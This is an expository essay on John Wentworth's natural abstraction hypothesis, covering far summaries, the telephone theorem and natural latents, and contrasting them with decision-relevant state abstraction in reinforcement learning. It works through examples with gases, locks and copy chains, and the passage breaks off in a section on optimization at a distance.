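# Information at a Distance and the Concepts That Acting Agents Need

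## The claim that concepts summarise what matters far away

John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, a conjecture about where concepts come from. He works on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what people want. He holds that words such as "tree", "gear" and "pressure" stand for short summaries of very complicated physical things. Each summary keeps what matters far away from the thing and drops the rest. Because the world determines which details matter far away, very different kinds of minds should end up with much the same concepts. Philosophers have long debated a similar question, whether some categories ("natural kinds") follow divisions in nature or only human convention. Wentworth's version differs by drawing on statistical physics and information theory, which gives researchers something they can calculate.

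### A gas in a box

Four litres of air at room temperature contain about 10^23 molecules. A complete description would need six numbers for each molecule, three for position and three for velocity. Hardly any of those numbers are useful for prediction. The gas law PV = nRT, where R is a constant, gives the pressure P on the walls to high precision from only the amount of gas n, the volume V and the temperature T. Wentworth (2020), in *Public Static*, uses the gas as his first example of abstraction, by which he means throwing away most of the information about a system while still answering some set of questions about it reliably.

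One reason so few numbers suffice is chaos. In a later essay, *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, Wentworth pictures the molecules as billiard balls. A ball starts at x = 0.8776134…, and an observer can measure only the first several digits. Each collision magnifies the unmeasured part of the position, so the large-scale motion comes to depend on the tenth digit, then on the twentieth, until the forecast is no better than a guess. But collisions don't change the total energy, so in a sealed and insulated box an error of one per cent in the initial energy is still one per cent an hour later. The best available forecast is then the probability distribution that fits the known energy and assumes as little else as possible, which physicists call the Boltzmann distribution. Wentworth argues that even a superintelligence could do no better, because its measurements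 would also have finite precision.

Quantities that stay predictable in this way are unusual. If a function from a million input bits to one output bit is picked at random from all such functions, someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits still has almost no idea of the output, because close to half of the 2^50 possible inputs give each answer. An observer who overlooks 50 molecules out of 10^23, by contrast, barely misjudges the total energy.

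Noise has a similar effect across space. *Public Static* points out that when someone types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages in the arithmetic unit don't affect anything more than a few microns away. Noise in the circuitry swamps them, and only the numbers reach the monitor. Likewise, an astronomer plotting the sun's course can treat another star as a point with a mass, a position and a momentum. Loosely, two things are far apart when many noisy variables lie between them, whether the gap is in metres, seconds or causal steps. Information at a distance is the part of a system's state that helps predict, or influences, variables that far away.

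Wentworth restricted the claim to far-away things because he wanted a way to choose which questions an abstraction should answer before looking at the abstraction itself. A street map of New York omits potholes, street widths and water mains. It is still a good guide to the shortest route from Times Square to Central Park, though someone repairing the road would need details it leaves out. If the permitted questions were whichever ones a given map happened to answer, anything would be a good abstraction of anything.

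### The hypothesis in three parts

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, split the conjecture into three claims:

1. *Abstractability.* For most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself can hold everything about it that is relevant far away.
2. *Human-compatibility.* These summaries are the concepts that people use in ordinary thought and speech.
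3. *Convergence.* Many kinds of mind, built in different ways, learn and use roughly the same summaries.

Abstractability is a claim about the world that could be true even if no minds existed, while convergence is a claim about minds. Human-compatibility connects human minds to the summaries that the world makes available. Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical. To test them, he proposed simulating a realistic system in fine detail, computing what information reaches its distant parts, and checking whether the result is small and whether a person would recognise it. He regards convergence as more mathematical, because he hopes for theorems about which learners pick up which summaries in which environments. Experiments would still have to guide the theorems. An experimenter would train a predictor or an agent in a simulated world whose abstractions are already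 known, then look for those abstractions inside the trained system.

His main argument for abstractability is that science works at all. An early physicist studying a sled on a slope might have suspected any of billions of influences, including the phase of the moon and curses on the hill, but controlling about a dozen is enough to get a consistent speed. A gear contains an enormous number of jostling atoms, yet its angle of rotation alone predicts its effect on the rest of the gearbox. These are good cases, but there is a selection effect, because scientists become known for work on systems that a few variables describe. Such successes are much rarer in the social sciences.

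In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth argues for convergence from how children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images of a million bits each, and a rule for recognising apples must return yes or no for every one. Learning the right rule by brute force would therefore take around 2^1,000,000 labelled examples, but a baby needs only one or two. Something must have narrowed the candidate rules before the baby heard the word, and natural abstractions would explain what. The arithmetic establishes that the candidates were narrowed but not what narrowed them, since babies also share an evolved brain, and they grab apples and put them in their mouths as well as look at them.

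Statements of the conjecture differ in how much of human thought they cover. In the 2021 statement, the summaries of what matters far away are "exactly" the high-level concepts that people typically use. In the interview, they are the concepts that people use "for the most part", and Wentworth makes the milder claim that "most human concepts work this way" in the slides for a talk, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. A single human concept built on another principle would refute the 2021 wording, but a critic of the milder claim would have to show that such concepts are common or important.

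### Four terms from probability

A *random variable* is a quantity whose value an observer is unsure of but can assign probabilities to, such as the next roll of a die or the speed of a particular molecule.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one random variable reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X), the entropy of X, is the initial uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after the observer learns Y. If a friend flips two fair coins out of sight and reveals only that they match, each coin still has one bit of uncertainty, but seeing either one would reveal the other, so their mutual information is one bit. An observer of the gas is in much the same position. The early measurements still carry plenty of information about the later state, but that information concerns how the leading digits of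 the positions and velocities relate to much later digits, which no instrument can read.

A *sufficient statistic* is a function f(X) that predicts Y as well as the whole of X does:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

The number of heads in 1,000 flips is sufficient for estimating a coin's bias, and the order of the flips adds no information.

A *Markov chain* is a sequence of random variables in which each one carries information about the later ones only through the next one. If X → M → Y is a Markov chain, anyone who knows M learns nothing more about Y from X. In an example from the online essay *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Alice draws random purple and green lines on a sheet, copies it, erases the purple lines from the copy and sends the result to Bob, who adds purple lines of his own. Alice's picture, the message and Bob's picture form a Markov chain. Carol has watched Alice draw and wants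 to predict Bob's picture. She can forget Alice's purple lines, because the green ones are a sufficient statistic for Bob's picture.

The far summary of a system X is a sufficient statistic of this kind, but f(X) must be sufficient for every variable Y that is far from X, and it should contain no more information than that requires. The purple lines on Alice's sheet are close-range detail, because anyone standing in front of the sheet can see them but information about them never reaches Bob. Wentworth's telephone theorem extends the idea to chains of any length.

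### Minds that watch and minds with hands

Carol, the astronomer and the observer of the gas only observe, which is typical of the formal work too. According to the programme's progress report, *The Plan*, its research in 2023 and 2024 dealt mostly with natural latents. A natural latent is a variable that makes the parts of a system approximately independent once someone knows its value, and that an observer can estimate from any of several parts. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Every large chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and for anyone who knows it, the molecules in one chunk give no further information about those in another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. They prove that the first agent can be certain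 of recovering her variable from the second agent's, whatever the second agent chose, exactly when hers is a natural latent. The theorem's conditions cover the agents' predictions and hidden variables, but not what either agent can do or wants to do.

Real minds act on the world through hands or something similar. To thread a needle, a person has to know where the needle's eye is to within a fraction of a millimetre, but its exact position makes no difference to anything across the room.

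The AXRP interview contains a small example of the difficulty. Wentworth observes that six numbers give the position and orientation of his water bottle, although it contains roughly a mole of particles. The host, Daniel Filan, replies that one would also need to know whether the lid is open. Wentworth allows a few more dimensions for the lid but maintains that the total stays in the single or low double digits, and he is surely right about that. But the lid belongs on the list because somebody may pick the bottle up and drink from it, and until somebody does, the lid affects next to nothing at a distance. So a short description can be the right one for a person who is about to act without summarising what matters far away.

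When Filan asks which agents the hypothesis covers, Wentworth answers that the mathematics does not explicitly address this yet. He suggests that the agents worth caring about are those that steer things far from themselves. Something that controls only a one-centimetre cube around it is of little interest except through its effects further off. An agent can achieve distant aims only through information that travels, so that is the information it will care about. This is a reasonable account of an agent's ends, but the means can depend on details close by. A surgeon wants her patient to be alive next year, long after the operation, and whether that happens can depend on a millimetre of tissue.

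The claim raises three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether information at a distance is real, in the sense that most physical systems have far summaries much smaller than themselves. Physics and simulation can answer this, and the gas and the chip suggest that the answer is often yes. The second is whether information at a distance is what agents need. An agent needs decision-relevant information, meaning the distinctions it must keep in order to choose its best action. Depending on what the agent wants and can do, those distinctions might match the far summary, include it along with much else, or overlap with it only partly. The third is whether information at a distance is what agents' concepts contain. Answering this requires examining actual minds, including the words people use, the skills they have, and the insides of trained neural networks.

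Wentworth's three parts do not match these questions exactly. Abstractability concerns the reality of information at a distance, while human-compatibility and convergence concern the contents of concepts. None of the three covers what agents need, although much of the argument from the world to the mind depends on it. If different minds learn the same summaries, the natural explanation is that the summaries are useful to all of them. Where agents need something else, that explanation does not apply, and only direct evidence can support the convergence claim.

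Wentworth is interested in the answer because of AI. People care about trees, cars and other people, and nobody knows how to describe these concerns in terms of particles or quantum fields. If machines learned the same concepts from the world as people do, engineers could look for "tree" or "person" inside a neural network and check how the network used it. They could also state the system's goals using concepts it already had. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* he expects that this would "dramatically simplify" alignment. The benefit shrinks if an agent's concepts depend heavily on its body and its job. A machine with unfamiliar sensors and tools might share people's concepts of pressure and trees but sort the things it handles into categories that no human language has words for, in which case engineers who found the familiar concepts inside it would have found only part of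 what guides its behaviour.

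## Information at a distance, defined and worked through

Alice's green lines were easy to pick out because her example has only one far-away thing in it, Bob's picture. Real systems have a great many, and a definition has to settle which ones count as far. The one that Wentworth gave in 2020, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, starts from a list of variables X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ that together describe some part of the world. Each variable Xᵢ comes with a set of "nearby" variables, which might be the wires within a few microns of it or its own state over the next few seconds. Everything outside the set is far from Xᵢ. The far summary is a function f(Xᵢ) that satisfies

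P(far variables | f(Xᵢ)) = P(far variables | Xᵢ)

This makes f(Xᵢ) a sufficient statistic for all the far variables together, and Wentworth looks for the smallest such statistic. He gives the example of a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The first hour may involve dozens of turns, but planning the last hour requires knowing only which highway the driver takes south and roughly when she will arrive.

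The nearby variables don't appear in the equation because Wentworth averages over them. To judge how much one voltage on a chip matters to the monitor, he lets the neighbouring wires take whatever voltages they are likely to have. This is harmless for most chips, but it can hide a lot of information. Suppose a drawer holds a one-bit coded message and a one-bit key chosen by a coin flip. A clerk will compare the two bits and telegraph "yes" abroad if they differ and "no" if they match. For an observer who averages over the key, the odds of "yes" are even whatever the coded bit is, so the far summary of the coded bit is empty. For someone who has seen the key, the coded bit determines the telegram. If the whole drawer counts as a single variable, its far summary is one bit, namely whether the two bits differ. The summary therefore depends on how one divides the world into variables, and someone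 who can see the neighbouring variables can use detail that the summary of a single variable discards.

### Setting things as well as seeing them

That equation suits an observer. A planner needs something else, because a good predictor may be useless as a lever. The needle of a barometer helps to forecast tomorrow's rain fifty miles away, but turning the needle by hand will not bring the rain. Wentworth therefore gives a causal version as well. It uses the notation do(X = x), which means that someone reaches in and sets X to x, overriding whatever would normally have determined it:

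P(far variables | do(f(Xᵢ) = f\*), do(Xₛ = xₛ)) = P(far variables | do(Xᵢ = x\*), do(Xₛ = xₛ))

Here Xₛ stands for any far variables that someone may also want to set, and the equation must hold for every detailed state x\* whose summary is f\*. The driver can plan to "reach the highway by noon" and work out the turns later, provided that every way of reaching it by noon has the same effect on Los Angeles. The second do() is needed because she will also choose a route within Los Angeles, and her morning plan has to work whichever route she picks.

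Taken literally, this is too strict for most physical systems. An engineer modelling air flow divides the air into small cells and records the density and temperature of each. If something pushed all the molecules in a cell into one corner, the cell's density would stay the same but the resulting flow would be very different. *Public Static* therefore offers weaker forms. Setting the summary can mean drawing a detailed state at random from those that fit the summary, or from those that some actual machine would produce.

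The choice has practical consequences. Programmers treat a memory cell as a 0 or a 1 and ignore its exact charge, which works for ordinary programs. A reader of *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* raised the row hammer attack as a puzzle. In this attack, software accesses one row of memory so often that charge leaks in the next row and flips bits there. The summary "0 or 1" works under the usual distribution of settings but fails under the attacker's. A planner can use the causal version to identify which differences in Xᵢ could affect distant things, but not which settings an agent can bring about or which effects it wants.

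### The telephone theorem

Neither equation guarantees that a far summary will be small. The informal argument is that it should be small because noisy intermediate variables wipe out fine detail. Wentworth turned part of this argument into a theorem in *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the party game in which each player whispers a message to the next and it ends up garbled.

One of his examples is a thermometer some distance from a toaster. The toaster is the original message, M₀. Layers of air surround it, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each enclosing the one before. Heat must pass through every layer in turn to reach the thermometer, so the layers form a Markov chain. Only unpredictable disturbances, such as small draughts, destroy information. If the air is always cooler than the toaster by a known amount, the observer can correct for it. For the gas in a sealed box, the layers are instead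 complete snapshots of the molecules at successive moments.

The proof begins with the information that two neighbouring layers jointly carry about the origin. There are two ways to add it up, depending on which layer comes first:

I(M₀; Mₙ) + I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁ | Mₙ) = I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) + I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁)

In a Markov chain, someone who knows Mₙ learns nothing more about M₀ from Mₙ₊₁, so the second term on the left is zero. Rearranging gives

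I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁) ≥ 0

Information about the origin can therefore never increase from one layer to the next, a result known as the data processing inequality.

Since mutual information can't drop below zero, the falling sequence must approach a limit. The losses can't add up to more than the amount M₁ carried, so if that amount is finite, they must shrink towards zero. Far enough out, each layer passes on almost everything about the origin that reached it, unless the message loses a fixed share of its content at every step.

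The rest of the proof concerns the form that the surviving information takes. Let fₙ(Mₙ) be the probabilities that an observer would assign to the possible values of M₀ after seeing layer n. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* proves, for variables with finitely many values, that a step from Mₙ to Mₙ₊₁ loses nothing about M₀ if and only if the two layers satisfy

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1

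Wentworth calls such an equation a deterministic constraint. If every player in the party game passes on a message as long as the one she heard, the length obeys such a constraint and stays the same to the end of the line, even if the words change. In the gas, the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box are preserved in the same way.

The proof does not limit how much information survives. If every layer were a perfect copy of the last, the theorem would still hold and the summary would be as large as the original. Wentworth wrote in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* that abstractability was "now basically proven", although he noted that the mathematics had not yet addressed the summary's dimension. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who reviewed the research programme in 2023, objected that low dimension was what the claim asserted. Wentworth accepted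 that he had put it too strongly. He had been relying on an intuition from physics that deterministic constraints tend to be few.

A reader of *The Telephone Theorem* noticed a further gap. The theorem is about how much information each successive layer carries about a fixed origin M₀, so fₙ(Mₙ) is a summary of the distant air from which an observer can learn about the toaster. The 2020 definition requires a summary of the toaster from which an observer can learn about everything far away. The mutual information is the same in both directions, but the summaries are functions of different variables, and a result about one fixed target doesn't show which details of a nearby object are safe to forget when there are many different targets.

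### Two bits passed down a line

A calculation shows how quickly noise destroys information. Let M₀ be a pair of independent fair coin flips, A and B. Each person in a line copies the pair from the person before, always getting A right but having a 10 per cent chance of getting B wrong. Two errors cancel, so after n steps the copy of B matches the original with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2. The information that copy carries about the original B is one bit minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with that probability.

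| Steps | Information about A (bits) | Information about B (bits) | Chance that the copy of B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.32 | 82% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.08 | 66% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.008 | 55% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.0001 | 51% |

The total starts at two bits and levels off at one, as the theorem requires. The deterministic constraint is that each person's copy of A equals the next person's. In the later rows, each step keeps about 64 per cent of the remaining information about B, and soon almost none is left.

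It never reaches exactly zero, though, which is a problem for the 2020 definition. After ten steps the copy of B is still right slightly more often than a coin flip, so anyone who forgets B predicts the tenth person's note slightly worse. The equation for the far summary requires exact equality, so strictly f(M₀) must include B at every finite distance. B can be dropped only if we set a tolerance. If we accept a loss of 0.1 bits, we can drop B after five steps, but with a limit of 0.01 bits we must keep it until the tenth. The person one place down the line should keep B, because they could guess it correctly nine times in ten.

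Information can also survive noise at every step. *The Telephone Theorem* describes cutting two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, then two to match each of those, and so on, discarding the old strings each time. Every cut adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ. No layer exactly determines any quantity in the next, but the number of strings doubles each time, so each step adds a smaller error to their average. In the limit, the average still measures the original length, with a standard deviation of only σ. The constraint becomes deterministic only in that limit, and the information survives because so many strings carry it.

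### How far is far

The layers lie in space in the toaster example, in time in the gas example, and along a series of copying steps in the examples of the two bits and the strings. A long path doesn't by itself destroy much information. Starlight, for example, crosses many light years of nearly empty space almost intact.

The far summary also depends on the radius at which "far" begins. Chan, Lang and Jenner used the example of a gear. Its rotation speed is visible to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy noise has erased it along with everything else about the gear. The same holds for distance in time, since nobody could recover the speed at the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains. At a radius of a few atoms, even the jostling of a single atom would count as relevant. A gear therefore has one far summary for each radius. Whether these summaries fall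 into separate levels or shade into one another is a further question.

This was the basis of their main objection to the theorem, which is that it describes only the limit of infinitely many layers, while nearly all the concepts people care about belong to finite distances. At any finite layer, the constraints may be inexact. In the infinite limit, information about the gear's speed is lost, just as information about the jitter of its atoms is. Wentworth agreed and said that the finite case had proved harder than he expected. The theorem can still be useful, because a quantity that decays very slowly will look conserved over any ordinary distance, but it doesn't specify how slow the decay must be or how long a distance counts as ordinary.

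*Abstractions as Redundant Information* tries to avoid relying on a particular sequence of layers. Suppose we measure the atoms in many small patches of the gear. We erase one patch's measurements, draw new ones at random from the probabilities that the other patches imply, and keep repeating this with different patches. The jitter in each patch soon bears no relation to its original values. The rotation speed persists because each time we erase one patch, all the others still record it. Wentworth argues that whatever survives this process includes everything that could travel through any sequence of layers, so one summary would serve for all of them.

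Wentworth's own worked example, a stick whose length is known only through n noisy measurements, has the same difficulty about limits. Each round of erasing and redrawing shifts the recorded length by around σ/√n, and after T rounds the shifts add up to about σ√(T/n). The length survives if n is much larger than T and is lost if T is much larger than n, so when both go to infinity, the result depends on which limit is taken first. Wentworth's practical answer is to keep whatever lasts a long time, which again requires someone to judge how long is long enough.

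### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell define natural latents without a chain or layers, using two exact requirements on observable variables X₁, …, Xₙ and a hidden variable Λ. *Mediation* means that the observables are independent given Λ, and *redundancy* means that each observable alone determines Λ.

In practice, the mediation and redundancy conditions need to hold only approximately. The colour of a bicycle frame is redundant because any patch of the frame in a photograph reveals it. But it probably doesn't mediate between patches, because they also share the lighting and the shape of the tubes. A die's unknown bias mediates between individual rolls, but no single roll reveals it. If the rolls are grouped into batches of 500, the bias also becomes approximately redundant, because any one batch gives a good estimate of it.

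In an earlier paper, the two researchers used a looser kind of latent, which each observable only helps to estimate. In their background note to the 2025 paper, they call that attempt mediocre, mainly because the looser latents gave much less satisfying guarantees.

Their central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. With two observables, X₁ and X₂, the mediator must carry everything they have in common, since otherwise they would still be related once someone knew the mediator. A redundant variable can be read from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, so it is something they have in common and can be read from the mediator too. A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable, and any two natural latents over the same observables contain the same information.

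An agent whose latent is natural can always recover it from a second agent's latent if the two agents make the same predictions, divide the observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and each have a latent that mediates between the two parts. This translation result follows from the central theorem. Conversely, if the first agent can always recover her latent under these conditions, it must be natural. The second agent might use X₁ as his latent, since nothing in X₁ remains to be explained once he knows it, or he might use X₂. She must be able to recover her latent in both cases, so it must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

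The theorems tolerate small errors. In one worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, seeing one batch leaves her with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. This result holds for just 2,000 flips, without taking a limit. But the general bounds grow with the number of observables, so they work best when a system divides into a few large parts.

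Natural latents don't always exist. An exact natural latent between two observables requires a deterministic constraint f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), as in the telephone theorem, and the observables must be independent given its value. This can fail in the line of copyists. Take M₀ as one observable and a later person's note as the other. Both contain A, so A is redundant. But they also share whatever is left of B, which is 0.53 bits between the original and the first copy and 0.008 bits between the original and the tenth, so A is a poor natural latent for neighbours but a good one for people ten places apart. Adding the original B to the latent would repair mediation for neighbours but break redundancy, because the first copy leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about B.

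Distance helps in that example, but it isn't part of the theorems. Wentworth and Lorell write that they usually picture the observables as separated in space or time, but that the mathematics doesn't require this. X₁ and X₂ could be a key and the lock it fits. A locksmith can read the pattern of cuts from either one, and once she knows the pattern, she can't learn anything about rust in the lock from scratches on the key. The pattern is a natural latent, or close to it, even though its fractions of a millimetre affect nothing across the street until somebody turns the key. So proving that minds can translate their natural latents doesn't prove that they share summaries of what matters far away.

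The theorems also take the division into observables as given, and a different division can eliminate a natural latent. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagined two particles on a line that are always either both to the left of zero or both to the right. The side is redundant, because the position of either particle reveals it. A physicist might equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the displacement from one particle to the other. The side is not redundant in that description, because the displacement doesn't reveal it. Wentworth replied that physics acts locally and so strongly favours some divisions over others. It would be odd, for instance, to build variables by mixing the states of five distant patches of space. This reply uses distance to choose the parts before the theorems are applied. That is sensible, but it doesn't exclude natural latents made of close-range detail, because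 the key and the lock are already local parts.

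## What an agent must know in order to act

A locksmith reads the pattern of cuts from a lock to make a key. What she needs to know depends on what she can do and what she wants, but the definition of a far summary includes neither. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error to collect reward, has a theory of abstraction that starts from an agent's possible actions and its goals.

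### From every prediction down to the best action

The theory describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The agent receives a reward R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, usually with each reward multiplied by a factor γ for every step of delay. Q\*(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. V\*(s) is the highest Q\*(s, a) among the actions available in s. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A state abstraction is a rule that sorts states into groups, so that the agent sees only which group the current state belongs to.

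Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, arranged the main kinds of grouping into a ladder with five rungs:

| States in one group must agree on | Is the best plan made from the groups always optimal? |
|---|---|
| the reward for each action and the chance of moving into each group | Yes |
| the total reward expected from each action, under every policy | Yes |
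| Q\* for every action | Yes |
| the best action and its value | Yes |
| the best action | No |

A grouping that satisfies one row also satisfies every row below it, so the lower rows allow larger groups. *Bisimulation* is a common name for the top row, though *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* shows that a bisimulation can be somewhat coarser than that row allows.

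A hallway from *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) illustrates the top rung. An agent in an empty hall wants to reach the exit, which takes up the far end. If the floor is 5 squares wide and 20 long, the agent can group the 100 squares into 20 rows and ignore its sideways position, because every square in a row gives the same reward for each action and leads to the same next row. The agent can still predict its reward and next row for any action.

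The bottom rung puts the whole hall in one group because the best action everywhere is to walk forward. An agent that already knows this needs no information about where it is. But an agent that still has to make a plan can choose badly if it uses these groups. Suppose a thirsty walker can choose between two wells. The best action at both is to lower the bucket, so the bottom rung groups them together. The far well's water is worth 10 to her, or 8 after subtracting 2 for the extra walk. The near well is almost dry and worth 1, so she should go to the far one. If she plans with the groups and weighs the wells equally, she expects 5.5 from either well, so she takes the shorter walk and gets 1. The fourth rung puts the wells in separate groups because their values differ.

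Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, give an example in which three of the rungs keep different variables. The state of their small grid world consists of X, Y, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and is never worth taking. An agent that must know Q\* for every action still has to keep the colour, because it determines the size of that penalty. X and Y are enough to determine the best action and its value. X alone is enough to determine the best action, but planning with only X produces a bad policy. Learning can require more information than planning. Q-learning, a standard method that updates its estimates of action values after every step, is guaranteed to settle on the right values with groups from the top three rungs but may never settle with groups from the fourth.

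None of the five requirements involves distance. The highest requirement resembles a far summary in that both are sufficient statistics, but it is used to predict the next reward and the next group, which may be very close to the agent. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes treating concepts themselves as state abstractions, so that a concept groups situations across which each action has about the same value. This view directly competes with the idea that a concept summarises what matters far away.

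The two approaches also measure error differently. A far summary needs a tolerance in bits, as the line of copyists showed, whereas a state abstraction can have a tolerance in reward. Suppose the agent groups states whose Q\* values differ by at most ε for every action. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* bounds the resulting loss at 2εR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 out of a possible 10. This guarantee is loose, but it limits how much reward the agent can lose. A tolerance of a hundredth of a bit does not, because the missing information could be about the colour of a wire or about whether the wire is live.

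### A lock with 7,776 codes

Consider a lock with five pins, each of which can have one of six heights. There are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible codes, and exactly one key fits each. Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Hierarchical Behaviours*, use a measure that gives the least an agent must learn about the state S in order to act optimally:

I(S; A\*) = min I(S; A), over policies that choose only optimal actions

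In their own grid world, an agent that can move in four directions needs only 1.27 bits per step to reach its goal, less than the two bits that would single out one direction in four. A locksmith has no such slack. If all codes are equally likely and she has one blank to cut, she needs log₂ 7,776 = 12.9 bits. Partial knowledge helps less than one might expect:

| Pins she has measured | Bits about the lock | Chance that her key opens it |
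|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 5.2 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 10.3 | 17% |
| 5 | 12.9 | 100% |

An observer in the street learns only whether the door opened. If the locksmith tries a key at random, the door opens with probability 1/7,776, and the result carries about 0.002 bits. This is information about the lock only if the observer knows which key the locksmith tried. For an observer who averages over all the keys, the door is equally likely to open whatever the code is, so the far summary contains no information about the code, as with the coded bit in the drawer.

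The 12.9 bits of decision-relevant information depend on the agent, its available actions and its goal, as well as on the lock. A firefighter with an axe needs none of them, and neither does a tenant who already has the right key. Someone who can feel the pins move can collect the bits gradually from feedback as she works. Two agents facing the same lock may therefore have good reason to describe it differently.

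### Means and ends

An argument by Wentworth seems to show that such details are unimportant. Suppose an agent's goals concern only things far from X. Only f(X) reaches those things, so two states of X with the same summary have the same consequences for everything the agent cares about. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer either state, and cares only about controlling f(X).

Wentworth also concludes that agents with quite different distant goals will compete to control the same summaries, especially those with far-reaching effects. In a strategy video game, a player can eventually move her units anywhere on the map, so what she can do much later depends on how many resources she has and hardly at all on where her units are now. He suggests that this is part of what people mean by "resources".

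A reader objected that low-level details may matter as means to an end. Wentworth replied that the end is the summary f(X) itself. The agent is indifferent between values of X with the same summary, and X affects its goals only through that summary.

The lock shows how much this reply settles. Let X be the lock together with the key that somebody puts in it. There are 7,776 × 7,776, or about 60 million, combinations, and 7,776 of them are matching pairs. For a tenant who only wants to sleep indoors, f(X) is one bit, whether the key fits, and every matching pair is as good as any other. Wentworth is right about that. But the tenant doesn't get to choose the pair. The lock already has some code b, and she chooses only the key a. Her best choice is

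a\*(b) = the key a that maximises E[u(Y) | f(b, a)]

where Y is where she sleeps and u(Y) is how much she likes it. Her goal depends on the lock and key only through f(b, a), which is at most one bit, but a\*(b) is different for every code, so choosing it takes 12.9 bits. The summary describes the situation after she has acted, and she needs the information before. Before she acts, the lock's own far summary does not help her, because it is empty.

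So the reply establishes which outcomes the agent is indifferent between, but not what it must know to bring one about. The same is true in the video game. Unit positions may no longer matter after an hour, but a player who puts her units in the wrong place for the next ten seconds can lose them and the resources she spent on them.

Wentworth could fairly point out that 12.9 bits is a tiny part of a full description of the lock. The tenant can ignore the grain of the brass and the motion of its atoms, so she still uses abstraction in the broad sense of discarding most of the detail. But the information she keeps differs from the information available far from the lock.

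### Someone has to work out the details

The causal version of the far summary has the same gap. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* says of the turns that take the driver to the highway by noon that "the details don't matter, we can work them out later". This assumes she will find a way there, and to do so she must know, when the time comes, which lane turns left.

Van Dijk and colleagues proved something useful about passing details on in this way. They split each decision between two levels. A higher level looks at the state S and picks a general option O. A lower level looks at the state again and picks the action A that carries out the option. The total information that the two levels take in is

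I(S; O) + I(S; A | O) = I(S; A) + I(S; O | A) ≥ I(S; A)

Together, the two levels can't take in less information than a single level would need. In the researchers' grid world, when the search was also set to keep the busier level's load low, the higher level took in 0.83 bits per step and the lower level 0.98. Each took in less than the undivided agent, which needed 1.27, but together they took in 1.81. Memory can reduce the average intake per step, because an agent that remembers its last move already knows something about where it is now. When the researchers let an option last for two steps in a smaller world, the total fell slightly below that of an undivided agent without memory, though the agent had to take in the remembered information earlier.

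The tenant who phones a locksmith is a higher level of this kind. She can say "open the door" without knowing anything about pins, as long as the locksmith finds out all 12.9 bits. Programmers have built agents this way since the 1990s. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of the field, describes "feudal" systems in which a manager sees a state stripped of low-level detail, and others in which each lower controller builds a representation useful only for its own task. The natural abstraction hypothesis might describe the manager's concepts quite well, but it would then apply to only one part of the agent, and the rest would need concepts of another kind.

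Sometimes the choice of means also changes the distant effects. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, discuss interventions on body mass index, which a person can lower through diet, surgery or, in principle, losing a limb. All three can produce the same index, but nobody expects them to have the same effect on health. Some theorists of causation have concluded that a model can't predict an action's effects unless it specifies which variables the action changes and how. Johnston and colleagues think this is too strict. Someone who changes her diet also walks down different supermarket aisles, but she can expect a healthier heart without ruling out the aisles as a cause. The paper is surely right that planners can leave most of the means unspecified. But it also describes an experienced science fiction writer whose data suggest that romance novels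 sell better. "Write a romance" sets a summary variable, and she can't learn from the data whether she can write a good one.

### Optimization at a distance

Wentworth later built distance into the definition of an agent, under the name "optimization at a distance". The usual picture draws a boundary around the agent and counts whatever crosses it as an observation or an action. He finds three problems with this:

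- Air molecules hit a person's hair all day, and these collisions cross the boundary without being actions in any ordinary sense.
- The boundary moves. Drivers often identify with the whole car.
- A boundary around a rock makes the rock a perfect optimiser of whatever it happens to do.

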